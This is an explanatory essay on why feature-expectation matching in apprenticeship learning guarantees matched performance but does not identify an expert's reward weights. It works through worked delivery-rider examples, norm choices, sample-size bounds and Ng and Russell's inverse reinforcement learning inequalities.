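# Why feature-expectation matching does not reveal an expert's reward weights

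## What is apprenticeship learning by feature matching?

Apprenticeship learning is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task from recordings of an expert at work, instead of from a written definition of good performance. Feature matching is one of these methods. A designer lists some measurable aspects of the task, called features. A computer totals each feature over the expert's behaviour, then searches for a way of behaving that produces the same totals. Abbeel and Ng (2004) set out the method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It is still a standard topic in robotics teaching, with its own section in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026).

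### Trade-offs that are hard to write down

The method grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to each situation, and it is easier to choose for some tasks than for others. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that spans economics and machine learning, contrasts chess, where a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which have no obvious reward formula.

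Abbeel and Ng used highway driving as an example of a task whose reward function is hard to specify. A driver wants to keep a safe following distance, stay away from the kerb and from pedestrians, hold a reasonable speed, perhaps favour the middle lane a little, and not change lanes too often. These goals conflict, and a reward function has to give each one a weight. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently choose the weights for "driving well". They remark in a footnote that the true reward, in plain English, might just be the driver's personal happiness, but a learning program needs it as a function of where the car is and what is around it.

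In practice, engineers guessed the numbers, watched the result and adjusted them until the behaviour looked right. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of two cars at a motorway merge. The designer might give +1 to any action that brings the cars' speeds closer together near the junction, and −1 to any action that makes their speeds differ more. This reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to tune it again. The program may also exploit a poorly chosen reward in ways its designer never wanted, which Gammelli and colleagues give as one reason to learn from demonstrations.

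Behavioural cloning, the most direct way to learn from demonstrations, copies the expert's action in each situation. It is simple and often works, but small errors accumulate and carry the machine into situations the expert never met, where it has nothing to copy. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If the robot has only learned to turn right at a certain junction, it has no guidance at a junction off the expert's route. If it has learned what the expert's routes have in common, such as higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a new route with the same advantages. Abbeel and Ng argued that a learner should try to work from the reward, not just from the actions, because reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is the most compact and transferable definition of a task.

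### States, policies and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of *states*, each describing the situation at one moment (such as the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car), and a set of *actions*, such as steering into the left lane. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A starting distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state.

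A *policy*, written π, is a rule for acting that assigns a probability to each action in each state. A rule that always prescribes the same action in the same state is the special case in which that action has probability 1.

A *discount factor* γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward received t steps after the start is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The *value* of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects, averaged over the randomness in the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own choices.

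Apprenticeship learning differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in that the learner is given recordings of the expert instead of the reward function R. The learner still has the rest of the problem, or at least a simulator that stands in for it.

To make the missing reward tractable, Abbeel and Ng assumed that it is a weighted sum of known features. Each state s has a list of k feature values, φ(s), each between 0 and 1. Their driving simulator had fifteen features. Five marked the car's position, in one of three lanes or off the road on either side, and ten marked the distance to the closest car in the same lane. The reward is then

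R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where the *weight vector* w holds one number per feature. A positive weight makes a feature worth having and a negative weight makes it worth avoiding. The expert's own weights, which the learner does not see, are w*. Abbeel and Ng required the absolute values of these weights to sum to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. They did not require the expert to be perfect. In their account the expert is trying to maximise this reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

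How restrictive a weighted sum is depends on the features, which can be as complicated as the designer likes. At the extreme, with a separate feature for every state-action pair, a weighted sum can represent any reward function. However, somebody has to choose the features beforehand. Linear rewards remain common. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as standard, and *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) adopts them partly because people can interpret them.

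### Feature expectations

When the reward is a weighted sum, the value of a policy splits into two parts, one depending only on behaviour and the other only on the weights. In the derivation, E is the average over all randomness when someone follows policy π, and sₜ is the state at step t.

value of π = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) ]

= E[ Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ]

= w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

The top line is the definition of value. The middle line substitutes the weighted sum for the reward. Since the weights are the same in every state and at every step, they come out in front of both the sum and the average, which gives the bottom line. What remains inside the brackets is a list of k numbers, the *feature expectations* of the policy:

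μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ].

So the value of a policy is w · μ(π), where each entry of μ(π) is the expected discounted total of one feature. If a car stays in the right lane at every step and γ is 0.9, the entry for "right lane" is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10, which is the most any feature can total. Arora and Doshi call μ(π) the "expected feature count" and note that it is also called "successor features" in reinforcement learning.

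For a reward of this form, μ(π) is all an evaluator needs to know about a policy. Two drivers may drive through different traffic and make different decisions at every moment, but if their feature expectations agree, their policies have the same value.

An observer can also estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, without knowing the weights. For each recorded run, the observer sums the discounted features over all the steps, then averages these sums across runs. This requires only the sequence of states, so the expert never has to explain a decision or report a reward. Each recording is finite, but discounting makes the missing part of the sum small if the recording is long enough. For the driving experiments, Abbeel and Ng estimated μ_E from a single two-minute drive that the simulator sampled ten times a second.

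*Feature matching* now has an exact meaning. It is the search for a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the expert's:

‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

The double bars with the subscript 2 denote ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences.

### A delivery rider with four options

For example, a delivery rider chooses once a day among four options. Each option has two features, time saved and safety, on scales from 0 to 1. Both are scored only for deliveries the rider makes, so a day without a delivery scores zero on both.

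| Option | Time saved | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No delivery | 0 | 0 |
| Highway | 1 | 0 |
| Back streets | 0 | 1 |
| Main road | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The expert always takes the main road.

In this example the features describe actions rather than states, which Abbeel and Ng's method handles essentially unchanged. Each day is a separate one-step problem, so no discounting is needed, and the feature expectations of "always take this option" are that option's row in the table. An observer who sees the rider take the main road every day for a month records μ_E = (0.8, 0.8). A new rider who also takes the main road every day matches μ_E exactly.

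An option's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose time saved and safety each had a weight of 0.5. The main road would then be worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, the highway and the back streets would be worth 0.5 each, and making no delivery would be worth 0. The observer has the table and the rider's choices but not the weights.

### Two goals

A trainer at the courier firm might watch this rider to teach the next rider, or a delivery robot, to do the job equally well. A transport planner deciding whether to build a cycle lane might watch the same rider to learn how much time the rider would give up for a safer street.

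The trainer's goal is apprenticeship learning, which means behaving as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward. The planner's goal is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring the reward behind observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives both goals as reasons to study inverse reinforcement learning. A recovered reward might help a machine acquire a skill, and it might also reveal what a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is optimising. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a survey, draws a similar distinction between methods that replicate behaviour directly and methods that learn the hidden objectives behind it.

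Abbeel and Ng's method sits awkwardly across that line, and I think this is where much of the later confusion starts.

The algorithm serves the trainer's goal, although its name contains "inverse reinforcement learning" and on each round it proposes a set of reward weights and finds the best policy for them. A policy that matches the expert's totals to within ε also comes within ε of the expert's value, for any expert weights in the permitted range, and Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. Gammelli and colleagues likewise present the method as a replacement for trying to recover w*. Other authors use matching to describe the planner's goal. For example, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) frames the search for the expert's weights as a search for weights whose best policy collects the expert's feature totals.

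The planner wants a rider's weights because they show how much of one feature the rider would trade for another. If the weights were 0.25 for time saved and 0.75 for safety, one unit of safety would be worth three units of time saved, and the planner could use that rate to predict choices among streets that have not been built. Economists have long wanted to know people's preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust cite the Danish tax on new cars, which has been among the highest in the world for so long that past data contain little evidence of what a cut would do. Economists who had estimated car owners' preferences could still simulate the cut, whereas a model that only summarised past behaviour would have had little evidence to work from.

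Rawat and Rust describe a much larger case in similar language. They say Google Maps trip data revealed how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model, estimated from 110 million trips, has 360 million parameters, so nobody could read it as a short list of weights.

People do interpret the weights when the reward is a short weighted sum. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) apply feature-expectation matching to records of payment fraud at Ant International, a digital payments company. They avoided writing the reward by hand because their assumptions about fraudsters' preferences might not match the real records and could bias the learned policy. One of their features marks a fraudster who switches cards but keeps the same device just after the system has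 rejected a payment as risky. Because the reward is linear, they can trace each part of an action's score to a feature like this one. They interpret the learned reward as capturing fraudsters' preferences, and the company's fraud analysts see cues from it on their screens.

The habit of interpreting the learned weights goes back to the original experiments. Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles in their simulator, from careful to deliberately destructive, and reported the weights for each learned policy alongside its feature expectations. They wrote that their theory makes no guarantee about any weights the algorithm finds, but that the values "generally make intuitive sense".

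## Why does matching guarantee good performance under every weighting?

The guarantee follows from one inequality about vectors. Suppose the learner's feature expectations μ(π) lie within a straight-line distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Take any weight vector w whose own straight-line length, ‖w‖₂, is at most 1. Abbeel and Ng limit the difference between the two policies' values like this:

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)|

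≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂

≤ 1 × ε = ε.

The top line combines the two values into a single product of the weights and the mismatch. The middle line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which holds because the product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, which is at most 1. The bottom line substitutes the two limits.

The proof needs a limit on w because multiplying every weight by 100 would multiply the gap by 100 without changing what the expert prefers. Abbeel and Ng limit the sum of the absolute values, ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, which is stricter than necessary. The proof requires only ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, and ‖w‖₂ is never more than ‖w‖₁ because squaring the sum of the absolute values gives the sum of the squares plus terms that cannot be negative.

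### A rider who is slightly off

Suppose a new rider at the courier firm picks a route at random each day. On average, out of every 200 days, this rider takes the main road on 195, takes the back streets on 4, and makes no delivery on 1. The rider's feature expectations are (0.78, 0.80), a distance of 0.02 from the expert's (0.80, 0.80). So the two riders' values can differ by at most 0.02 under any weights in the unit ball. Here are five such weightings, with time saved first and safety second.

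| Weights | Expert's value | New rider's value | Gap | Best option and its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 | Main road, 0.80 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.784 | 0.016 | Main road or highway, 0.80 |
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 | Highway, 1.00 |
| (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | Back streets, 1.00 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.80 | −0.79 | 0.01 | No delivery, 0 |

These values are all averages, so the guarantee covers only average performance. The new rider delivers nothing on one day in 200, while the expert never has such a day. Abbeel and Ng also average over starting states, so a learner could do worse than the expert from one start and make up for it from another. Gammelli and colleagues rule this out by requiring a match from every starting state. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) extends the result from the average reward to its whole distribution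 across runs, again for any weights between −1 and 1. However, the family of policies may become too large to search.

### The limit on the weights fixes the distance to match

Straight-line distance is the right measure of a mismatch only when the limit on the weights is a limit on their straight-line length. If a learner at (0.77, 0.76) falls short of the expert by 0.03 on time saved and 0.04 on safety, the largest possible gap in value depends on which weights are allowed.

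| Limit on the weights | Worst weights for this learner | Largest gap | Matching distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares sum to at most 1 (2-norm) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.05 | Straight-line distance (2-norm) |
| Absolute values sum to at most 1 (1-norm) | (0, 1) | 0.04 | Largest single difference (∞-norm) |
| Each weight between −1 and 1 (∞-norm) | (1, 1) | 0.07 | Sum of the differences (1-norm) |

The norm in the last column is the *dual* of the norm in the first, defined as the largest gap that any weights in the ball can produce. For the 2-norm, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) states that the worst-case difference in value equals the straight-line distance between the feature expectations. The worst weights point in the direction of the mismatch. For the 1-norm, Brown and Niekum (2017) showed in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*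 that the worst case puts all the weight on the feature with the largest difference.

Abbeel and Ng's theory limits the expert's weights by the 1-norm, but their algorithm searches over the 2-norm ball and measures the match by straight-line distance. This is safe because the 2-norm ball contains the 1-norm ball, but it can be stricter than necessary. With k features, the straight-line distance can be up to √k times the largest single difference, or about 3.9 times for the driving simulator's fifteen features.

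*Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) treats the set of permitted weights as the designer's choice, and feature matching results from one such choice. If the designer allows only weights that are zero or positive and sum to 1, the largest gap is the learner's worst shortfall on any one feature, and the learner is not penalized for collecting more of a feature than the expert does.

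### Why a match favours no weighting

Because some weights in the ball always reach the bound, the totals lie within ε of each other exactly when the values do under every weighting in the ball. A successful match therefore means the same thing whichever weights the expert holds, so it is not evidence for one weighting over another.

The last row of the riders' table is the extreme case, with weights of (−0.5, −0.5). The expert dislikes both features under these weights, and the main road is the worst of the four options. The new rider still comes within 0.01 of the expert's value, as under (0.5, 0.5), where the main road is the best option. An observer who thought these two weightings equally likely before hearing about the match should still think so afterwards.

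The weights a learner used to find a matching policy may differ from the expert's, because many different weights will in general produce policies with the same feature totals. Gleave and Toyer (2022) make this point in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, though they consider it reasonable to call weights an estimate of the expert's if a matching policy is optimal for those weights. Treating the learner's weights as an estimate also assumes that the expert is maximising something, which the proof above does not require.

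The observer can learn about w only by making a further assumption about how the expert's behaviour depends on w. If the expert always takes the best option, the weights (−0.5, −0.5) are ruled out, because staying at home would have been better. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are also ruled out. If the expert may fall short of the best option by as much as 0.2, perhaps from habit, (1, 0) and (0, 1) become possible again. This reasoning uses only the expert's totals, the other options and the assumption, not the new rider's totals.

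Brown and Niekum point out that the mismatch limits the learner's loss against the best possible policy only under the same assumption, that the expert is optimal. Otherwise, the expert's own shortfall must be added. For example, under weights of (1, 0), the new rider is 0.02 behind the expert but 0.22 behind someone who takes the highway.

### Almost as good, and almost as bad

The absolute value signs in the proof make the bound two-sided, so an apprentice who matches the expert's totals can do neither much worse nor much better than the expert. Syed and Schapire object in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that if the expert is far from optimal, the apprentice will be too. They remove the upper limit in their own algorithm by assuming that the designer knows which features are good and which are bad.

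This hardly matters to a trainer with a competent expert. It matters more to anyone who takes good imitation as a sign that the learner has understood the task, because a learner can match a poor expert as closely as a good one.

### When the features leave something out

The proof also assumes that the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the listed features. Suppose the courier firm discovers a canal path that scores (0.8, 0.8), the same as the main road, but has cobbles that hurt the expert's wrists. Under weights of (0.5, 0.5), the main road is worth 0.8 to the expert, but the canal path is worth only 0.5 because the discomfort, which no feature measures, lowers its value by 0.3. A new rider who takes the canal path every day matches the expert's feature totals but does 0.3 worse.

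Syed and Schapire quantify this effect. Let ε_R be the *representation error*, the largest difference in any state between the true reward and the best available weighted sum. This error can recur at every step, so it can add up to ε_R/(1 − γ) over a run. It can also count twice, once by undervaluing the expert's policy and once by overvaluing the learner's. The guarantee therefore loosens by 2ε_R/(1 − γ). In the courier example, the best weighted sum gives both routes the average of their true rewards, so ε_R is 0.15. With only one step, the extra term is 0.3, which equals the new rider's loss.

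Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) states more bluntly that the guarantee of doing no worse than the expert is lost when the true cost lies outside the assumed class. Both descriptions are fair, because the original ε no longer holds and the looser limit is useful only when the missing part of the reward is small. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 per state allows a loss of 10 when the largest possible total is 100. The observer also cannot directly measure ε_R, because that would require the true reward.

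### How many recordings are enough

So far we have assumed that the expert's feature expectations are known exactly, but in practice the observer estimates them from m recorded runs. Abbeel and Ng worked out how many runs are enough. Their proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of bounded random quantities differs from its true mean.

1. Multiply each feature's total by (1 − γ), so that it lies between 0 and 1. For one feature, the chance that the average over m runs is wrong by more than τ is at most 2exp(−2τ²m).
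2. With k features, the chance that at least one of them is wrong by more than τ is at most k times as large, 2k·exp(−2τ²m).
3. Set τ = ε(1 − γ)/(2√k). If every feature is within this margin, the whole estimated vector is within ε/2 of the truth in straight-line distance. The other ε/2 is left for the learner's own mismatch.
4. Require the chance of failure to be at most δ, and solve for m.

The result is

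m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ),

where log is the natural logarithm. Take fifteen features, a failure chance δ of 0.05 and ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, which means a tolerance of one tenth of the largest total a feature can reach. Then m is 3,000 × log 600, or about 19,200 recorded runs. Halving the tolerance multiplies this by four. With γ = 0.99 and the same tolerance, stopping each run after about 230 steps adds an error of at most ε. The driving experiments used one recording per style, so this theorem gives them no useful assurance.

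The number of runs is large partly because of the choice of norm. When the 1-norm limits the weights, the error bound depends only on the worst-matched feature, and the margin doesn't have to shrink by a factor of √k. Syed and Schapire's bound measures error this way, so k appears only inside the logarithm. With the same settings and no other errors, it gives about 11,500 runs, and they believed their analysis also applied to Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. But their constant is nine times larger, so the bound is an improvement only with more than nine features.

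Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated both bounds for small gridworlds with four features. Keeping the loss below a tenth of the difference in performance between an optimal and a random policy would take 1,624,056 demonstrations by Abbeel and Ng's formula and 3,654,126 by Syed and Schapire's. Trinh and colleagues called such bounds highly impractical. Brown and Niekum found a similar problem on grids with eight features and γ = 0.9. After one demonstration, Syed and Schapire's upper bound on the loss was 142.59, although no policy in those grids could lose more than 20.

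Brown and Niekum's own method used one demonstration to limit the loss to about 0.94 under 95% of the rewards that remain plausible, not under all of them. The limit is also much tighter because they assumed that the expert is more likely to take actions that are worth more under the expert's reward. Here, that assumption replaces thousands of recorded demonstrations. The matching guarantee does not need an assumption of this kind.

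The 2004 formula gives a sufficient number of runs, which may be more than a learner needs. In *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) studied a learner that sees the expert's features but not the expert's actions. They proved that on some tasks every algorithm needs a number of expert samples proportional to 1/(ε(1 − γ))², and gave an algorithm that needs no more than this, up to logarithmic factors. Their hard case has two states, one good and one bad, and an optimal expert who spends only slightly more than half the time in the good one. It takes about 1/ε² samples to tell which state is the good one. If the learner also sees the actions, and the expert always acts the same way in the same state, a number proportional to 1/ε can be enough. The steep dependence on ε therefore comes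 from working from features alone, even if the constants in the 2004 formula are larger than necessary.

### A test with known weights

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a task where they knew the true weights because they had drawn them at random. The world was a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 cells. Each block had one feature, which was 1 when the agent was inside the block and 0 otherwise. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of the time the action failed and the agent moved at random. Abbeel and Ng set each block's weight to zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise drew it uniformly between 0 and 1, then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. They discarded any grid with fewer than two rewarding blocks. The expert followed the optimal policy for these weights, with γ = 0.99.

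In one set of runs the algorithm received the expert's exact feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng plotted the remaining distance to them after each round. In a second set they varied the number of recorded runs from 1 to 100,000 and compared the method with three simpler ones:

- One copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere.
- Another chose actions in each block with the frequencies the expert had shown there.
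- The last always took the expert's most common action in the block.

Feature matching came close to the expert's performance after a few recorded runs, far fewer than the other methods needed. The two block-based methods never did, because a good route often requires different actions in different parts of the same block. When Abbeel and Ng told the algorithm which blocks had non-zero weights, it needed even fewer runs. The formula gives about 100,000 runs for 64 features and the tolerance used above, far more than the algorithm needed in this experiment.

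The comparison somewhat favors feature matching. The algorithm was given how the grid responded to each action, so it used the recordings only to learn what the expert was trying to achieve. It also returned a set of policies, and its score was the value of the best policy in the set as a fraction of the expert's value. Identifying that policy requires the true weights, which a real user would not have.

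The experts in this experiment were optimal, so their recordings carried some information about the weights. To check how much of it the algorithm recovered, Abbeel and Ng could have compared the algorithm's weights with the ones they had drawn, but their plots show only the distance to the expert's totals and the value achieved.

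## Which weightings are consistent with an expert's behaviour?

If the expert is optimal under their own weights w*, the expert's feature totals rule out any weighting under which another policy does better. How much this narrows the possible weightings depends on which other policies the expert could have followed.

### The attainable set

The *attainable set* contains every list of feature totals that some way of behaving would produce. For the delivery rider, it includes the totals for the four options, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.8). The rider can also alternate between options. Taking the highway on half the days and the main road on the other half gives (0.9, 0.4), the midpoint between the totals for those two routes. By varying the proportions, the rider can reach every point in the four-sided figure with these corners, called the *convex hull* of the four points, and no point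 outside it.

Longer tasks work the same way. Abbeel and Ng note that if a policy picks one of two others at random at the start and follows it throughout, its feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs. The attainable set therefore contains every weighted average of its points. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper about over-optimised rewards, describes each policy by the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. With finitely many states and actions, the set of possible frequencies is the convex hull of finitely many points, one for each deterministic policy. Feature expectations are weighted sums of these frequencies, so the attainable set is also the convex hull of finitely many points. It is a *polytope*, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, with flat sides and sharp corners.

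In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) call the set of achievable feature expectations the feature expectations polytope. They point out that nobody can compute it by listing policies, because the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. For Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 grid with four actions, that number has nearly ten thousand digits.

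### The rider's possible weights

A weight vector w is consistent with an optimal expert if

w · μ_E ≥ w · μ for every μ in the attainable set.

It is enough to check the corners, since the value of an average is the average of the values and can never exceed the best of them. For a rider who always takes the main road, with w₁ for time saved and w₂ for safety, there are three comparisons:

- The main road is at least as good as no delivery if 0.8w₁ + 0.8w₂ ≥ 0.
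- It is at least as good as the highway if 0.8w₁ + 0.8w₂ ≥ w₁, which simplifies to w₁ ≤ 4w₂.
- It is at least as good as the back streets if 0.8w₁ + 0.8w₂ ≥ w₂, which simplifies to w₂ ≤ 4w₁.

The last two comparisons together give w₁ ≤ 4w₂ ≤ 16w₁, so neither weight can be negative, and the first comparison adds nothing. The main road is therefore best exactly when the ratio of the weight on time saved to the weight on safety lies between 1:4 and 4:1. The consistent weight vectors, drawn as arrows from the origin, fill a wedge of about 62 degrees out of 360.

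A rider with weights (0.8, 0.2) and another with weights (0.2, 0.8) can both take the main road every day without missing a better option, although each is indifferent between it and one other route. The first would give up four units of safety to save one unit of time, and the second would give up only a quarter of a unit. The transport planner wanted to know this exchange rate, but the riders' behaviour leaves it uncertain by a factor of sixteen.

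More recordings of the same rider would not help, because each extra day adds the same point. Recording the actions as well as the totals would not help either, because two policies with the same totals have the same value under any weights and so are consistent with the same weights. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch state more generally, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

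The wedge is an example of a *normal cone*, the set of all directions in which a given point is the furthest point of a shape. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) also defines the rewards that fit an optimal expert as a normal cone, restricted to a standard scale. The set is a cone because any positive multiple of a consistent weight vector is also consistent. Every weighting between two consistent ones is consistent too, because adding two inequalities that hold gives another that holds.

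### Corners, edges and the interior

The size of the cone depends on where the expert's totals lie in the attainable set. Four habits of a rider show the possibilities.

| Habit | Totals | Position | Consistent weights (time saved, safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road every day | (0.8, 0.8) | Corner | Any ratio from 1:4 to 4:1 |
| Highway every day | (1, 0) | Corner | w₁ ≥ 0 and w₁ ≥ 4w₂ |
| Main road and highway, half the days each | (0.9, 0.4) | Edge | Exactly 4:1 |
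| Highway and back streets, half the days each | (0.5, 0.5) | Interior | Only (0, 0) |

At a corner, a range of weight directions fits the expert's behaviour. The highway rider's cone of such directions spans about 104 degrees, even wider than the main-road rider's. It includes putting all the weight on time, and it also includes giving safety a negative weight.

On an edge, the two routes must be worth the same, or the rider would do better by always taking the more valuable one. Setting w₁ equal to 0.8w₁ + 0.8w₂ gives w₁ = 4w₂. With two features, this fixes the ratio of the weights. With more features, it removes one dimension of uncertainty. If the attainable set has k dimensions, an expert on a flat face of dimension d leaves a cone of possible weights with k − d dimensions, so a corner leaves k and an edge leaves k − 1. With fifteen features, an expert on an edge could leave fourteen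 dimensions open.

At an interior point such as (0.5, 0.5), only zero weights are consistent with the rider's behaviour. For any non-zero w, the rider could collect more value by moving a short distance from that point in the direction of w while staying inside the attainable set.

A rider who alternates between two routes reveals more than one who never varies if the rider is exactly optimal, but few observers would believe that of a real person. The rider may take the highway on dry days and the main road on wet ones, in which case the 4:1 ratio does not describe the rider's weights. The interior case depends just as much on exact optimality. The new rider in the previous section had totals of (0.78, 0.80), only 0.02 from the expert's, but this point lies slightly inside the figure, so the only weights that make the new rider exactly optimal are zero.

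Kim and colleagues fix this by letting each demonstrator fall short of the best policy by up to a stated amount, ε. With ε = 0.02 and non-negative weights that sum to 1, the new rider's weight on time saved can range from about 0.18 to 0.80. The expert's range, with no tolerance, is 0.20 to 0.80.

### Ng and Russell's inequalities

The account above compares the expert with whole policies. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes all the rewards that make a policy optimal without such comparisons. It starts with the case where each state can have its own reward, so R is a list with one number per state. We can relabel the actions so that the expert chooses a₁ in every state. P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under a₁, and Pₐ is the table under another action a.

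1. The value of following the expert's policy from each state is V = R + γP₁V, the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. A policy is optimal in every state exactly when nobody could gain by deviating from it once and then returning to it. The reward in the current state is the same either way, so only the next state matters, and the condition is P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state.
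3. Substituting for V gives the result:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

These inequalities are linear in R. The grid has 16,384 states with three alternative actions each, so there are 49,152 inequalities, which a computer can handle.

Suppose a courier chooses each hour whether to wait for orders in an east square or a west square, and always chooses east. Then V(east) = R(east)/(1 − γ) and V(west) = R(west) + γV(east), so the condition V(east) ≥ V(west) reduces to R(east) ≥ R(west). Both a slight preference for the east square and a strong fear of the west one satisfy this condition.

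For rewards that are weighted sums of features, *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) restates the result in terms of feature expectations. In each state, it compares the feature expectations after the expert's action with those after each alternative, assuming that the expert's policy is followed afterwards. Each comparison restricts the weights to one side of a hyperplane through the origin, and the weights consistent with the expert's behaviour are those that meet all of these restrictions.

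This version requires the expert to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never visits, so it can rule out more weights than the expert's totals do. Brown and Niekum give the example of a grid of six cells, some white and one grey, in which the agent heads for an exit. The full policy shows that both colours have negative weights, and that grey is bad enough for the agent to go round it even from the top right cell. A single recorded route from another cell is compatible with equal weights for the two colours. A route from the top right cell would have been as informative as the full policy.

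Setting every reward to zero satisfies all the inequalities, for any expert whatsoever, because every policy is then equally good. Any constant reward does so too. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver that has only the inequalities to go on may return such a reward. Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing among the solutions. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the resulting optimisation problem:

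maximise Σₛ (gap in state s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|, with every |R(s)| at most R_max.

The gap in a state is the difference between the expert's action and the next best one, measured by the left-hand side of the inequalities. The first term favours rewards that clearly separate the expert's policy from its rivals. The second penalises large rewards and tends to set most of them to zero, more so as λ increases. The limit R_max is necessary because doubling every reward would otherwise double the gaps. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains these rules as heuristics for finding a clear and simple reward, and notes that Ng and Russell allowed for other useful heuristics.

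The rules help a designer who needs some usable reward, but the weights they select are not evidence of the expert's own. For the main-road rider, with each weight between −1 and 1, the smaller of the gaps to the highway and the back streets is at most their average, 0.3(w₁ + w₂), and reaches it only when the weights are equal. So the rules select (1, 1) for any λ below 0.3 and (0, 0) for any λ above it, whether the rider's true ratio is 3:1 or 1:3. The max-margin and projection methods also pick one weight vector, using rules explained in the next section.

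Komanduru and Honorio sort problems into three types, which correspond to the interior, edge and corner cases. In the first, only constant rewards fit, including the zero reward, and these fit any behaviour. In the second, other rewards fit, but the expert's policy always ties with some alternative. In the third, infinitely many rewards fit, even when rescaled versions count as one, and some make the expert's policy strictly the best. If the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities from data, no finite sample is enough for the second type, because the slightest error can turn the problem into one of the other types. For the third type, they prove that a sample size growing roughly with the square of the number of states is enough. With high probability, their method then recovers a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal, but it could be any reward in the cone.

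### Differences that never affect a choice

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Rescaling all the weights by a positive number is one example, which is why we have been comparing ratios. The only other harmless changes add the same amount to the value of every policy.

The weights can change without changing how policies rank whenever some combination of features has the same total under every policy. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator has such a combination, because the car is always in exactly one of five marked positions. With γ = 0.9, the discounted totals for those five features add up to 10 however the car drives. Adding 0.1 to all five weights therefore adds 1 to the value of every policy and leaves their order unchanged. Only the differences among these five weights can affect how policies rank, so a positive weight on the right lane does not by itself show that the driver likes that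 lane. Geometrically, the set of attainable feature expectations has no width in this direction, so even an expert in the middle of the set is consistent with nonzero weights that give every policy the same value, as well as with zero weights.

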